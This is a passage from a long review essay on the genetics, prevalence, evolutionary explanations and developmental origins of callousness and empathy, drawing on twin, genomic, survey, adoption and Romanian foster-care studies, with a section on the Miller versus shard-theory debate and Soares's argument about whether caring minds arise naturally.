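| Self-reported empathy | 32% | 11% |
| Reading feelings from eyes | 28% | 5.8% |
| Antisocial behaviour | about 50% | 7.7% |

Twin studies give higher estimates of heritability than DNA studies, partly because the DNA estimates include only the additive effects of common variants. Identical twins also share rare variants, which may have larger effects, and combinations of genes that matter only together, so twin studies count these too.

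Twin estimates may also be well above the true values. Identical twins may live more similar lives than fraternal twins, and if some genes work only in combination, doubling the difference between the identical-twin and fraternal-twin correlations overstates genetic influence. The twin and DNA studies also used different measures. The 32% estimate for self-reported empathy comes from only 250 pairs of twins, who answered a shortened version of the questionnaire. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the gap between the twin and DNA estimates is real genetic influence that the DNA studies miss. The DNA figures are best read as rough minimums.

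Even the low estimates show that genetic differences have some influence on empathy, but a DNA test could not identify unkind people. With a heritability of 11%, a perfect genetic score based on common variants would leave 89% of the variation in self-reported empathy unexplained, and no existing score is close to perfect.

### Do the same genes affect caring and intelligence?

Researchers can also use these studies to estimate a genetic correlation, which measures how closely the genetic influences on two traits are related. It is 1 if the influences match completely, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if those that raise one trait lower the other proportionally.

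The genetic evidence on antisocial behaviour counts against a clean separation of kindness from intelligence. Tielbeek and colleagues found that antisocial behaviour has genetic correlations of −.40 with intelligence and −.46 with years of schooling, so genetic variants associated with antisocial behaviour tend to be associated with lower intelligence too. But most of the genetic influence on antisocial behaviour and intelligence is independent, because a correlation of −.40 means they share about 16% of their genetic variance (the square of −.40).

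However, antisocial behaviour is a poor measure of callousness. Its genetic correlations with depression (.63) and smoking (.54) were both stronger than its correlation with intelligence. Depressed people and smokers aren't especially unkind, so the measure probably reflects a good deal of impulsiveness and general misfortune. The same problem made crime a poor guide to whether intelligent people care more.

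A genetic correlation also doesn't prove that any gene acts on both traits directly. A child who finds schoolwork hard may get bored, leave school early and fall in with delinquents. Genes that affect learning would then appear to affect delinquency too. Parents also pass on neighbourhoods and incomes along with their DNA, so a variant can appear to affect a child's behaviour when it is only correlated with the child's circumstances.

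The genetic correlation of −.40 also doesn't match the ordinary correlations between intelligence and antisocial behaviour. The genetic contribution to the correlation between two traits is their genetic correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of their heritabilities. If intelligence and antisocial behaviour are each 50% heritable, this contribution should be −.40 × √(.50 × .50), or −.20. But the pooled correlations of intelligence with conduct disorder and antisocial personality disorder were only −.11 and −.13. The measures and samples differ, so the figures needn't agree exactly, but the genetic overlap may be weaker than −.40 when rarer variants are included.

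The same formula gives a rough limit for coldness. The affective facet of Hare's checklist had a correlation of −.16 with intelligence. If genes were responsible for all of that correlation, and heritability is 67% for coldness and 50% for intelligence, the genetic correlation would be −.16/√(.67 × .50), or about −.28, an overlap of less than 8% of the genetic variance. It could be stronger only if the environment pushed in the opposite direction, for example if good schools made children both cleverer and colder. This calculation applies a figure for British children to adults, so it can't replace a direct estimate, but it suggests that most of the genetic influence on coldness has little to do with intelligence.

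The studies of empathy support the same conclusion. Skill at reading people's feelings from their eyes had a genetic correlation of .34 with both schooling and children's cognitive ability, but self-reported empathy had no significant genetic correlation with schooling. We would expect this if working out what people feel is partly an intellectual skill and caring about them is not.

But some of the Empathy Quotient's questions are about understanding other people rather than caring about them, and all of them ask people to judge themselves. Its genetic correlation with the eyes test was only .18, so people who think of themselves as empathic are not necessarily good at reading faces. Schooling is also an imperfect measure of intelligence. *Shared genetic aetiology between cognitive functions and physical and mental health* found a genetic correlation of .72 between years of education and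 a test of reasoning, so persistence, health and family money may account for some of what schooling measures. A weak genetic link between empathy and reasoning could therefore have escaped notice.

The evidence supports partly different genetic causes, with a modest overlap that is clearest for bad behaviour. A large genomic study of callousness itself would provide much better evidence.

### Traits that genes build in everyone

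Heritability measures how much of the variation in a trait among people is due to genetic differences, so it can be low even for a trait that depends entirely on genes. Genes build a hand with five fingers in nearly everyone, and most people with fewer lost them in accidents, so genetic differences explain little of the variation in finger number. Similarly, a gene variant that has replaced all its alternatives in a population, a state called fixation, may be essential to a trait but can't account for differences between people in that population.

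Much of what produces kindness could be basic machinery that every healthy baby inherits. Twin studies couldn't detect that shared machinery. They would detect only the genes that make it work slightly better or worse in some people. A heritability of 48% for affective empathy therefore doesn't mean that genes produce 48% of a person's empathy and upbringing produces the rest.

Genetic correlations have the same limit. Kindness and intelligence might both depend on thousands of genes that hardly vary from person to person, such as those that build working nerve cells, and still have a genetic correlation of zero.

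A trait can also be highly heritable even if no gene specifies it. Tall people are more likely to enjoy basketball, partly because they tend to win at it, and height is highly heritable. A love of basketball could therefore be heritable even if everyone who has it acquired it by playing.

### Miller and the shard theorists

These limits matter for an argument that began in 2022 between the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller and two AI researchers, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner. Pope and Turner had proposed *shard theory*, an account of how people acquire values. In their view, the genome supplies only "crude, genetically hard-coded reward circuitry". As a child learns about the world, this circuitry reinforces some ways of thinking and acting, and each becomes a "shard" of value that is active in certain situations. Pope and Turner hoped that studying this process would help them learn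 how to give an AI good values.

Part of their case was that genes can't directly specify most of what people value. The brain cells involved in an adult's idea of death differ from person to person, so no gene can wire those cells to fear in advance. By the same reasoning, no gene could wire a baby's brain to care about other people's welfare, because the baby doesn't yet have that idea.

Miller thought this was too close to the view of the mind as a blank slate. He pointed out that twin studies had found some heritability in nearly every human trait that researchers could measure reliably, including political and religious values. A 2015 meta-analysis of 17,804 traits found an average heritability of 49%, typically with little influence from shared environment. The 48% for affective empathy is close to that average. He also argued that if genes supplied only a few simple rewards at the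 start, their influence should fade as people learn, but the heritability of many traits rises with age.

Pope replied that he guessed genes explain about half the variation in a given trait, including values. He wrote that shard theory was mostly about how genes influence values and didn't strongly predict any particular heritability, though it probably ruled out extreme genetic determinism. Turner agreed that evolution could favour genes that tend to produce people who care more about their own group. He denied only that the genome could specify a circuit that fires when, and only when, someone thinks about death.

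Pope and Turner are right that a trait can be heritable and still be learned. Suppose babies differ genetically in how unpleasant they find the sound of crying. A baby who finds it very unpleasant will learn many ways to avoid making others cry, and may in time come to care about them. A baby who barely notices it will learn fewer, as in Blair's account of why some children never stop hitting. Callousness would then be heritable even though nobody inherited concern for others directly. Steven Byrnes, whose work on the brain influenced shard theory, made a similar point. People with similar innate rewards may take years to find the friends, beliefs and habits that suit them, so heritability can rise with age because people learn.

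Miller's evidence does count against the view that people differ in their values mainly because their parents taught them differently. Some readers could take shard theory that way, and Pope admitted that he and Turner should have been clearer. But because twin studies cover mostly ordinary homes, they can't show how a much worse or much better home would affect a child's kindness. Adoption studies test parents' influence more directly.

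Miller also had a reply that doesn't depend on heritability. Genes don't have to specify where an idea sits in the brain, he argued, because natural selection keeps whatever genes produce the right behaviour in a normal environment. We can't trace how genes build a hand either, but they plainly do. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks kindness can't be an evolved adaptation, but a weaker one to Pope and Turner, who accept that evolution shapes what people care about and want to know what it puts in a baby's brain to bring that about. Concern for strangers could be present at birth, like the blink reflex, or it could be something nearly everyone acquires through years of experience, like the desire for banknotes.

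But if Pope is right that shard theory is compatible with any heritability short of the extremes, then twin studies give no reason to believe it either. Both sides can explain why callousness is heritable and why most people are not callous. They disagree about whether people evolved something specifically for caring about others, or a few simpler rewards from which caring usually grows. Twin studies are of little help with that question because they examine differences between people, which leaves out whatever evolution gave to everyone.

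## Surveys and evolutionary models: how often kindness fails to develop, and why

Nearly everyone seems to inherit what it takes to care about other people, yet some people end up caring very little. Surveys can roughly estimate how many. Their number is also a puzzle for evolutionary theory, because psychopathic traits are moderately heritable. Natural selection should have made callousness very rare if it led people to have fewer children, or spread it to everyone if it led them to have more.

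### Counting callous people

In 2021 Ana Sanz-García and her colleagues pooled 15 surveys of 11,497 adults outside prisons and clinics. Their meta-analysis, *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, estimated that 4.5% had psychopathy. But estimates from individual samples ranged from 0% to 21%, and the average depends heavily on whom the researchers surveyed and what they counted as psychopathy.

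| Samples included | Estimated prevalence | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.5% | 1.6% to 7.9% |
| Rated on a version of Hare's checklist | 1.2% | 0% to 3.7% |
| Assessed in other ways, mostly by questionnaire | 5.4% | 1.9% to 9.5% |
| General community | 1.9% | 0% to 5% |
| University students | 8.1% | 5.7% to 10.6% |
| Staff of particular organisations | 12.9% | 3.2% to 24.7% |
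| Men | 7.9% | 1.6% to 15.8% |
| Women | 2.9% | 0.5% to 5.9% |

Students are probably not four times as likely as other people to be psychopaths. Two of the student surveys counted anyone as a psychopath who agreed at least mildly with eight of 16 callous or manipulative statements, and a student who just likes to sound cynical could do that. Four other surveys counted people who scored far above the average of a reference group, usually by two standard deviations. On a bell curve, about 2.3% of any group scores at least two standard deviations above its own average, so this method would label some people psychopaths even if everyone in the reference group were kind.

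Any cut-off on a continuous trait is partly arbitrary. On a bell curve, 6.7% of people are at least 1.5 standard deviations above average, 2.3% are at least 2 above, and 0.6% are at least 2.5 above. Moving the cut-off by half a standard deviation therefore changes the rate by a factor of three or four. Definitions that require several traits at once give lower rates still. In *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults*, Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues (2022) applied six such definitions to 682 people, counting a trait when it was at least one standard deviation from the average. All six gave low rates, largely because of arithmetic. About 16% of people are that far from average in a given direction on any one trait, but if four traits were unrelated, fewer than one person in a thousand would be that far out on all four.

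The checklist figure of 1.2% is more believable than the overall 4.5%, because a trained rater has to find evidence of the traits, but it still comes from an odd mixture of people. One study left out men with antisocial personality disorder, which would lower the rate, while another looked only at American managers and executives. In the study of managers and executives, 3.9% of 203 people scored 30 or more (Ene, Wong and Salali, 2022, *Is it good to be bad?*). That is eight people, so the true rate among similar managers could be about 2% to 8%.

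The best single survey is probably *Prevalence and correlates of psychopathic traits in the household population* (2009), by Jeremy Coid and his colleagues. They used a 12-item version of the checklist to assess 638 people aged 16 to 74 in households across England, Wales and Scotland. After weighting the sample to match the population, they estimated the prevalence at 0.6% (confidence interval 0.2% to 1.6%), using a cut-off of 13 out of 24. Sanz-García and her colleagues describe that cut-off as the usual threshold for a milder, subclinical level. The usual cut-off for psychopathy itself is 18, so people above it must be rarer still.

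Household surveys miss prisoners, who are much more often psychopathic. In the checklist's North American reference samples, 15.7% of male prisoners scored at least 30. But few people are in prison at any one time. If one adult in 500 is a prisoner, counting them raises the national rate by only about 0.03 percentage points. Most psychopathic people are therefore free. In a country with 50 million adults, even 0.6% is 300,000 people, several times as many as most countries of that size keep in prison. They need not be successful, but they cannot all be as bad at running their lives as Cleckley's patients were.

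None of these figures measures how many people lack kindness. Sanz-García and her colleagues left out surveys that measured single facets of psychopathy without defining the whole condition, so they give no rate for coldness alone. The checklist also misses cold people who keep the law. About one adult in a hundred seems to be markedly psychopathic by Hare's standard. Several times as many may be very cold, and nobody knows how many have no concern for anyone.

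### Callous men in small societies

All 15 surveys come from rich Western countries, so the callousness they found could be partly a product of modern life. Ene and her colleagues mention the idea that competitive, individualistic societies encourage it. *Psychiatric labeling in cross-cultural perspective* (Murphy, 1976) provides some evidence that callousness is older and more widespread. Yupik speakers near the Bering Strait had a word, *kunlangeta*, for a man who knows what he ought to do but doesn't do it. Such a man might lie and steal repeatedly, avoid hunting, and take advantage of women while the other men were away. When the anthropologist Jane Murphy asked what people would once have done about him, one man answered that somebody would have pushed him off the ice when nobody was looking.

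Murphy also lived among the Egba Yoruba of Nigeria, who had a word for malicious, uncooperative people who always go their own way. They used a different word, *were*, for madness. According to *The Shaman and Schizophrenia, Revisited*, the word covered people who heard voices that others couldn't, laughed at nothing or tore off their clothes. So Yoruba farmers made much the same distinction between madness and bad character that Pinel and Prichard had struggled to make.

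These reports show that people outside the West recognised such characters, but not how common they were or what they felt. A *kunlangeta* sounds irresponsible as well as cold. Better evidence is scarce. *Self-reported psychopathy in the Middle East* found only a handful of studies of psychopathy in non-Western cultures. In one of them, Iranian prisoners' scores on a short form of the checklist grouped much as North Americans' do, although the pattern differed somewhat for the items on arrogance, deceit and lack of emotion. Ene and her colleagues know of no study that has measured psychopathy in a small-scale society, the kind in which most human evolution took place.

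### People who give a kidney to a stranger

At the other extreme, some people care far more about strangers than most people do. *Choosing Not to Eat Meat* cites an estimate that about 4,000 people in the United States gave a kidney to a stranger between 2001 and 2022, or about 180 a year, and more than 1,000 did so in the United Kingdom. Researchers like to study these donors because they make a large sacrifice that nobody expects of them. *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns* points out that people who are generous in a laboratory may only be following social norms, but norms can hardly explain an act this rare.

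In 2014 Abigail Marsh and her colleagues scanned the brains of such donors. *Psychopathy to Altruism* reports that the donors had a larger right amygdala than other people, even after adjusting for total brain size, and responded more strongly to fearful faces. Psychopathic people tend to have a smaller right amygdala than average and a weaker response to fearful faces. *The neurodevelopmental precursors of altruistic behavior in infancy* treats donors and psychopaths as two ends of one range, with most people in between.

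A later study, *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists* (Amormino, Ploe and Marsh, 2022), compared the moral views of 61 donors with those of 58 similar people. The donors cared more than the comparison group about preventing harm, but no more about any other moral concern. They were also keener on helping everyone impartially, though no more willing to harm one person to benefit others. The researchers call this roughly the reverse of the pattern in psychopathy.

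Responding strongly to a frightened face is not the same as wanting to help the person, and the scans can't show whether the donors were born with that response. The rarity of donation also doesn't show how rare the motive is, because many kind people are too old or ill to donate, or have never thought of it. But if concern for others does vary along a single range, with donors at one end and callous people at the other, then callous people may simply be at the low end of ordinary variation. An evolutionary explanation should account for that range as well as for how common callousness is.

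### Harmful mutations that keep coming back

One explanation is that callousness harms those who have it, so natural selection removes it, but new mutations keep reintroducing it. Suppose a gene helps build concern for others, and in each generation one copy in 100,000 mutates into a version that works less well. Carriers of this version have, on average, 1% fewer surviving children than other people.

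If the variant makes up a share q of all copies of the gene, selection removes about 0.01 × q in each generation, while mutation adds about 0.00001. While the variant is very rare, mutation adds more than selection removes, so it becomes more common. It stops when the two are equal:

0.01 × q = 0.00001, so q = 0.00001 / 0.01 = 0.1%

Biologists call this *mutation-selection balance*. A harmful variant's frequency settles near its mutation rate divided by the fraction by which it reduces a carrier's number of children. Since everyone has two copies of most genes, about 0.2% of people would carry this variant. Even if it made all of them markedly psychopathic, that would be too few to explain the 1% of people who are. A variant with such a drastic effect would probably also reduce a carrier's number of children by more than 1%. If the reduction were 10%, the variant's frequency would settle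 at 0.01%.

This explanation therefore requires many variants. Suppose there are 5,000 places in human DNA where a variant like the one above can weaken concern a little. The average person would carry ten of them, and about 1.4% of people would by chance carry 18 or more. These people might be markedly callous, even though each variant had very little effect. Everyone else would carry some, so concern for others would vary smoothly from person to person.

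A smooth range is what psychologists find, and genomic studies have found no single variant with a large effect on empathy or antisocial behaviour. Very rare variants could also account for some of the gap between twin and DNA estimates of heritability. (Common variants can be part of the explanation too. One that cost only 0.01% of a person's children would settle at about 10%, although luck would matter a good deal at so small a cost.)

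The weak point is the assumption that callousness leads people to have fewer children. Gutiérrez and Valdesoiro (2023), in *The evolution of personality disorders*, report that personality disorders as a whole cause little reproductive disadvantage. They also note that the disorders are up to 45% heritable and affect 9% to 12% of people, which they think is hard to reconcile with the idea that the disorders are simply malfunctions.

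### Exploiters who do well while they are rare

The alternative is that callousness is an advantage, but only while it is rare. Male bluegill sunfish come in two forms. Large males grow slowly, build nests and guard the young, while small "sneaker" males dart in and fertilise eggs in other males' nests. Sneaking works well when there are plenty of nests to raid and badly when most males are sneakers. When a trait's success depends on how common it is, the process is called *frequency-dependent selection*. In 1995 the psychologist Linda Mealey proposed that it also maintains psychopathy. A callous person can exploit a population of trusting people, but if exploiters become common, they meet one another more often and everyone else grows wary.

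A made-up example shows how this could keep exploiters rare without eliminating them. Let p be the share of exploiters in the population. A carer's fitness, or expected number of surviving children relative to some standard, is 1 − 0.5p, because each additional exploiter does carers some harm. An exploiter's fitness is 1.02 − 1.5p. Exploiters therefore have a 2% advantage when they are very rare, but lose it quickly as their share grows.

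| Share of exploiters | Carers' fitness | Exploiters' fitness | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.995 | 1.005 | Exploiters increase |
| 2% | 0.990 | 0.990 | No change |
| 5% | 0.975 | 0.945 | Exploiters decrease |

The population settles at 2%, where 1 − 0.5p equals 1.02 − 1.5p. Everyone there is worse off than in a population without exploiters, but no carer would have more children by being callous. After a small disturbance, the gap from 2% shrinks by only about 2% per generation, so it would take some 35 generations, or nearly 900 years, to halve. Even if this explanation is right, the rate in a modern survey may therefore partly reflect conditions that no longer exist.

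The balance point also depends on how easily exploiters can hide. Ene and her colleagues describe hunter-gatherers who live in camps of 30 to 40 people, depend on each other's food and ostracise those who don't cooperate. If everyone's reputation is so well known that a lone exploiter has a fitness of only 0.99, carers do better at every frequency, and exploiters die out. If exploiters can move to a new town whenever people find them out, and a lone exploiter's fitness is 1.05, they settle at 5%.

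Supporters of this idea point out that psychopathy is uncommon and that psychopathic people do exploit others. In experiments on cooperation, students and prisoners with more psychopathic traits cooperate less. But the other two explanations also fit these facts. A measured prevalence of 1% or 2% gives the theory little support, because the figure depends on the cut-off.

A more basic objection, from Ene and her colleagues, is that people have psychopathic traits to varying degrees, whereas a sunfish is either a sneaker or it isn't. Biologists know of fixed cheater types among insects and fish, but have little evidence of them in highly social species. People are also flexible, and in the invented case the population would be just as balanced if everyone cared for others 98% of the time and exploited them the other 2%. Frequency-dependent selection could therefore explain why most people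 are occasionally selfish without explaining why a few are consistently callous.

### Callousness as a response to danger

Children might also become callous because of where they grow up. Some evolutionary psychologists argue that a dangerous childhood prepares people to take risks, have children early and invest little in each of them. Suppose a patient parent raises four children if she survives to middle age and none if she doesn't, while a careless parent has children early and averages 2.5 whatever the survival rate. If 80% of people survive to middle age, the patient parent averages 3.2 children and does better than the careless one. If only half survive, she averages 2 and does worse.

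Marco Del Giudice and his colleagues have proposed how childhood could produce this change. In their *adaptive calibration model*, danger repeatedly sets off a child's stress response, and over time the body adjusts that response, sometimes by turning it down. The child is then less troubled by threats, shame and other people's disapproval, which makes it easier to take risks and exploit people. The researchers expect this pattern mostly in boys, because males have more to gain from competing for mates.

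Some findings fit an evolutionary explanation. Psychopathy is more common in men, and psychopathic adults are more likely to have had poor or criminal parents. Ene and her colleagues describe a study of male convicts by Janko Međedović's group. Men with more of the affective traits of psychopathy had more children if their own parents had abused drugs or alcohol than if they hadn't. We would expect this if coldness helps men have more children after a bad start in life.

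Twin studies give the theory less support. A violent home or a dangerous neighbourhood should usually show up as an effect of shared environment, and most twin studies of psychopathic traits find hardly any. The theory could still be right if a harsh home produces callousness only in children with certain genes, because the usual twin calculations would count that effect as heritability. But it would then depend on genetic differences as well, and would have to explain why selection preserved them.

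The underlying theory is also vague. Biologists use mathematical models to predict how long-lived or fertile a species will be. Ene and her colleagues cite critics who say that psychologists have mostly borrowed the vocabulary and relied on intuition about which traits go together.

### Do callous people have more children?

The obvious way to test these explanations is to compare how many children callous people and others have. The mutation explanation requires callousness to reduce the number of children people have, while frequency-dependent selection requires callous people to have about as many as everyone else once the population is in balance. If callousness is a response to danger, it should increase the number of children mainly among people who grew up in danger.

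For the newest study, *Adaptiveness of dark personalities*, Međedović and Hromatko (2025) surveyed 690 Croatians aged 21 to 66. Psychopathy scores had almost no correlation with number of children (−.01). When they adjusted for age, sex, education, income, size of town and three other unpleasant traits, each extra point on a five-point psychopathy scale predicted about 19% more children. Sadism, or enjoyment of other people's suffering, predicted fewer children with or without the adjustments. They suggest that selection may now favour psychopathy, though they call their evidence for this less conclusive than their evidence about sadism.

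The adjusted result is hard to interpret. Adjusting for age makes sense, because many 25-year-olds will have children later. Adjusting for sadism is more questionable. Psychopathy and sadism had a correlation of .55 in this sample, so a psychopathic person is usually also more sadistic than average, and natural selection acts on the whole person. If callousness leads people to have more children, but the cruelty that tends to come with it reduces the number by as much, callousness may have no reproductive advantage in practice.

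Earlier results conflict. Ene and her colleagues found some studies in which psychopathic people had more children, at least one in which they had fewer, and others in which only the interpersonal traits, such as charm and manipulation, were associated with having more. *Do Criminals Live Faster Than Soldiers and Firefighters?* found no difference in number of children between its three groups. It suggests contraception as one reason, since promiscuous people can now easily avoid unwanted children. Modern birth rates may therefore be weak evidence of whether callousness helped people have more children 20,000 years ago.

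Reproductive success also depends on whether children survive. Berg, Kuja-Halkola and colleagues (2026), in *Mortality in offspring with parental criminal convictions*, studied 4.2 million births in Sweden and found that infant mortality was 11% to 39% higher when a parent had a criminal conviction. A conviction is not a measure of callousness, and poverty may account for some of the difference. If five babies in 1,000 die, a 39% increase means about two more deaths, which hardly affects the size of the next generation. But if a quarter of all babies die, as may have been common in the past, the same increase would raise the figure to about 35%. Ene and her colleagues report that psychopathic traits, especially the antisocial ones, are also associated with earlier death.

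Even with better measures, these studies would be far too small to detect the fitness differences of about 1% or 2% that the models depend on. If researchers split the Croatian sample into a more psychopathic half and a less psychopathic half, they would have a good chance of detecting a difference in number of children only if it were at least about 18%. To detect a difference of 1%, they would need roughly 220,000 people. So the fertility data are evidence against psychopathy having a large effect on reproduction in either direction in modern countries, but we can't use them to choose between the models.

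### Other evidence for and against the models

If evolution shaped callous people to exploit others, they should spare their relatives, who share many of their genes. Ene and her colleagues describe one study that tested this using the files of 289 violent men. The higher a man's score on Hare's checklist, the less closely he tended to be related to his victim. A general breakdown of concern for others would not obviously produce this pattern. But psychopathic men may see less of their families or rob more strangers, and nobody seems to have repeated the study.

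If psychopathy is an adaptation for exploiting others, psychopathic people should also be good at it. Gutiérrez and Valdesoiro think some psychopaths seem "finely designed to trap prey", and mention that they can judge how vulnerable people are from the way they walk. Ene and her colleagues cite experiments in which psychopathic people appear sincere when they are lying. Yet in the pooled laboratory studies, psychopathic people were slightly worse than others at working out what people think and feel. They were also slow to learn from losses, and the coldest people had slightly lower IQ scores. These weaknesses are surprising in a specialist at deception, but less so if callousness comes from many slightly harmful mutations, because the same mutations could damage several abilities at once. The genetic overlap between antisocial behaviour and low intelligence also fits this explanation.

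The evidence slightly favours mutation-selection balance, mainly because psychopathic traits vary smoothly, involve many genes and tend to come with other weaknesses. Callousness as a response to danger may also explain some of the variation, especially among men with very bad childhoods. The idea that psychopaths are a separate human type, like sneaker sunfish, has the least support. However, a weaker version of frequency-dependent selection, in which selection only keeps people varied in how much they care, would be very hard to distinguish from the mutation model with existing data.

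### Is callousness a failure?

Saying that kindness *failed* to develop in someone assumes that callousness is a malfunction. The word fits if callousness comes from harmful mutations. On this account, selection favoured people who cared about others, but in a few people the mechanisms that usually produce this concern don't work properly, much as some babies are born with a faulty heart valve. The prevalence of callousness is then a rough measure of how often human development goes wrong in this way. A failure rate of about one in a hundred would be quite low for something so complicated, though too high for an engineered structure such as a bridge.

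If frequency-dependent selection maintains callousness, then callousness is not a failure of development, just as a sneaker male is not a failed parental male. Callous people would be callous because the trait helped their ancestors reproduce, and its prevalence would reflect how many exploiters a population can support. That prevalence would not measure how reliably human development produces kindness in people who lack the exploiters' genes. Callousness that develops in response to danger is also not a failure if it helps a child in a dangerous place, but it might be one if an ordinary childhood triggers it by mistake.

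Psychiatrists face the same question when they decide whether psychopathy is a disorder. Ene and her colleagues quote an influential definition by Jerome Wakefield, in which a disorder must be harmful by society's standards and involve a mechanism that fails to perform the function it evolved for. Almost everyone agrees that psychopathy is harmful, at least to other people, so the argument is about whether a mechanism has failed. Gutiérrez and Valdesoiro add that evolutionary biologists have found altruism hard to explain, but never selfishness.

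### Why callousness has not taken over

Not everyone is callous, so the gene variants behind callousness have not spread to the whole population. In *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), Nate Soares sets out an argument that starts from this fact. If some simple change to human psychology gave people many more children, everyone would have it by now. Becoming a sociopath (his word for a psychopath) looks like a simple change, yet it hasn't spread to everyone. The likely reason is that people are good at spotting cheats and would-be partners who don't really care about them. Those who don't care therefore do worse, and real caring is robustly useful.

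Soares reports this argument as evidence people give for a view he rejects, that a young mind, even an artificial one, will commonly come to care about the other minds it grows up among. The argument still deserves attention, because it would mean that kindness is common for a reason rather than by luck.

Callousness is heritable, so selection could act on it, and humans have lived in groups long enough for selection to have had a large effect. A genetic variant with a steady 1% reproductive advantage would go from one copy in 10,000 to 99% of copies in about 1,400 generations, or some 35,000 years. If callous people had always had that advantage, nearly everyone would be callous. So callousness can't have been the better strategy for most people during most of human history.

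Exploiters can fail to reach fixation even if caring isn't always better. In the invented case, they stay far from fixation, but they have more children than carers whenever they make up less than 2% of the population, and the two do equally well at 2%. The absence of fixation is evidence that kindness is reliably advantageous only if mutation-selection balance is what keeps exploiters from spreading. The evidence slightly favors that explanation, which gives the argument some support.

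Callousness may also be rare because the conditions that favor it arose too recently for selection to have made it common. Exploiting strangers is easier when there are many of them, and farming, which led to towns, began only about 12,000 years ago, or 480 generations. A variant that gained a 1% advantage at that point would have risen from 0.01% of copies of the gene to only about 1.2%. Nobody has shown that this happened, but callousness would be rare today whether selection was keeping it rare or had only begun to spread it.

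The claim that people can spot those who don't care is also less certain than it sounds. Cleckley's patient Max fooled the professionals at a hospital for months. Ene and her colleagues found that psychopathic people often make a good first impression, and that researchers know very little about how often such people succeed in manipulating others or who falls for it. People who live with them for years are probably much better at spotting them. The *kunlangeta* had a reputation, and risked being pushed off the ice because of it.

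Even if caring was an advantage throughout human evolution, that was mainly because it won people allies. Soares argues that a mind could win allies in other ways, such as through a long record of honesty. People can do this to some extent, like the selfish but far-sighted player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. But a person has to keep it up for a lifetime, among people who watch his face and talk to each other about him, and most callous people are impulsive. Actually caring may therefore have been the easiest way for humans to be trusted. Caring would matter much less to someone who never lost patience and could hide what he felt.

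## Upbringing and treatment studies: can kindness be taught where it did not develop?

Even if genes make some children more likely to become callous, a good upbringing might prevent much of it. This is hard to test in ordinary families, because parents who pass on genes for callousness may also be cold at home. A parent's coldness may also be an effect of the child's behaviour as well as a cause, since it is hard to be warm to a child who never seems sorry. Researchers have dealt with these problems by studying adopted children and, in one case, by drawing children's names from a hat.

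### Adopted toddlers

In 2016 Luke Hyde and colleagues reported on 561 American children, most of whom had joined their adoptive families within days of birth. The biological mothers answered questions about their own antisocial behaviour, including its most serious and illegal forms. When the children were 27 months old, their adoptive mothers rated them for early signs of callousness, such as a lack of guilt. A biological mother one standard deviation more antisocial than average had a child who was, on average, 0.16 standard deviations more callous, but no more defiant or inattentive. The biological mothers did not raise the children, so their influence was presumably genetic, although a mother can also affect her child during pregnancy.

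The researchers had also filmed some of the adoptive mothers for three minutes while their 18-month-olds tidied up, and counted remarks such as "good job". Children who heard more praise were less callous nine months later, even after the researchers adjusted for how callous they had seemed at 18 months. An inherited tendency towards callousness could also develop differently depending on how much the adoptive mother praised the child. The biological mother's antisocial behaviour predicted callousness more strongly when the adoptive mother gave little praise (0.24), and made practically no difference when she gave a lot (0.01).

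*Conduct disorders and psychopathy in children and adolescents* summarises another analysis of these families, which suggests that some of the children inherited fearlessness. Fearless biological mothers tended to have fearless toddlers, who tended to become callous unless their adoptive mothers were very positive with them.

Three minutes of praise is a limited measure of a child's upbringing. The adoptive mothers who gave the praise also rated the children's callousness, and a mother who praises readily may rate her child more favourably. The adoptive families were well off, and few of the toddlers had serious behaviour problems.

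Studies of identical twins provide another check, because a difference in how parents treat them can't come from a difference in their genes. One study found little sign that harsh parenting makes a child callous. Waller, Hyde and colleagues (2018), in *Parenting is an Environmental Predictor of Callous-Unemotional Traits and Aggression*, concluded from another group of twins that it does. But parents may be harsher to one twin because he is already more difficult.

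### Children from Romanian institutions

If a little more praise in a comfortable home makes some difference, extreme neglect might make a much larger one. After Romania's communist government fell in 1989, foreign families adopted many children from institutions that had given them hardly any individual care. Kumsta, Sonuga-Barke and Rutter (2012), in *Adolescent callous–unemotional traits and conduct disorder in adoptees*, used data from a study that followed 165 children adopted from Romania into the UK and 52 adopted within it. When the children were about 15, parents and adolescents filled in a questionnaire about callous-unemotional traits.

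Kumsta and his colleagues' results don't establish their conclusion that deprivation can produce callousness. They counted the highest-scoring fifth of their own sample as callous, so they would have found callous adolescents whatever the children had been through. The callous group had not spent significantly longer in institutions than the rest.

Their more useful finding is that 19 of the 22 adolescents whose parents rated them as highly callous did not have conduct disorder. Kumsta and colleagues suggest that protective adoptive homes may have kept callousness from turning into bad behaviour. If so, the families improved the children's conduct without making them care. However, these adolescents are not good examples of people who are callous but intelligent, because their average IQ was 89, compared with 98 for the less callous ones, and more of them had attention-deficit/hyperactivity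 disorder.

A trial in Bucharest gives much better evidence about deprivation. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* reports that the trial began in 2001 with 136 children from six institutions, who were on average 22 months old. The researchers drew names from a hat to assign half of them to foster families they had trained. The others stayed in the usual system, where most remained in institutions at first, although the researchers did not prevent anyone from leaving later. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have been alike in their genes and early history.

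Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues (2015), in *High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits following Early Deprivation in Boys*, assessed 95 of these children when they were nearly 13. As a group, they were more callous than 50 children who had never lived in an institution. Among the boys, those assigned to foster families were less callous than those who had stayed in institutions, apparently because foster parents responded more when a child was upset. General warmth did not explain the difference.

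The result has weaknesses. About 30% of the children were missing by this stage, and girls showed no comparable benefit. Pasalich, Aquilina and colleagues (2023), in *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality*, also point out that the groups differed in how many children scored above a cut-off but not in their average scores. Nobody randomly assigned foster parents to be responsive, so the explanation is less certain than the effect.

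Still, the trial is good evidence that children need something from their caregivers to develop concern for others. It also helps explain why twin studies find so little effect of shared environment. Severe malnutrition stunts children's growth, but extra food adds little to the height of children who already eat well. Similarly, most families in a twin study may give a child enough comfort for concern to develop, so the differences between those families matter much less than the difference between a family and an institution.

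Callousness after neglect may also have a different origin from callousness in a child who was always fearless. Pasalich and his colleagues describe a theory that some children have strong emotions but learn to "switch off" after abuse or neglect because the feelings are unbearable. If so, these children did develop concern, and therapy might only have to make it safe for them to feel it again.

### Treating callous children

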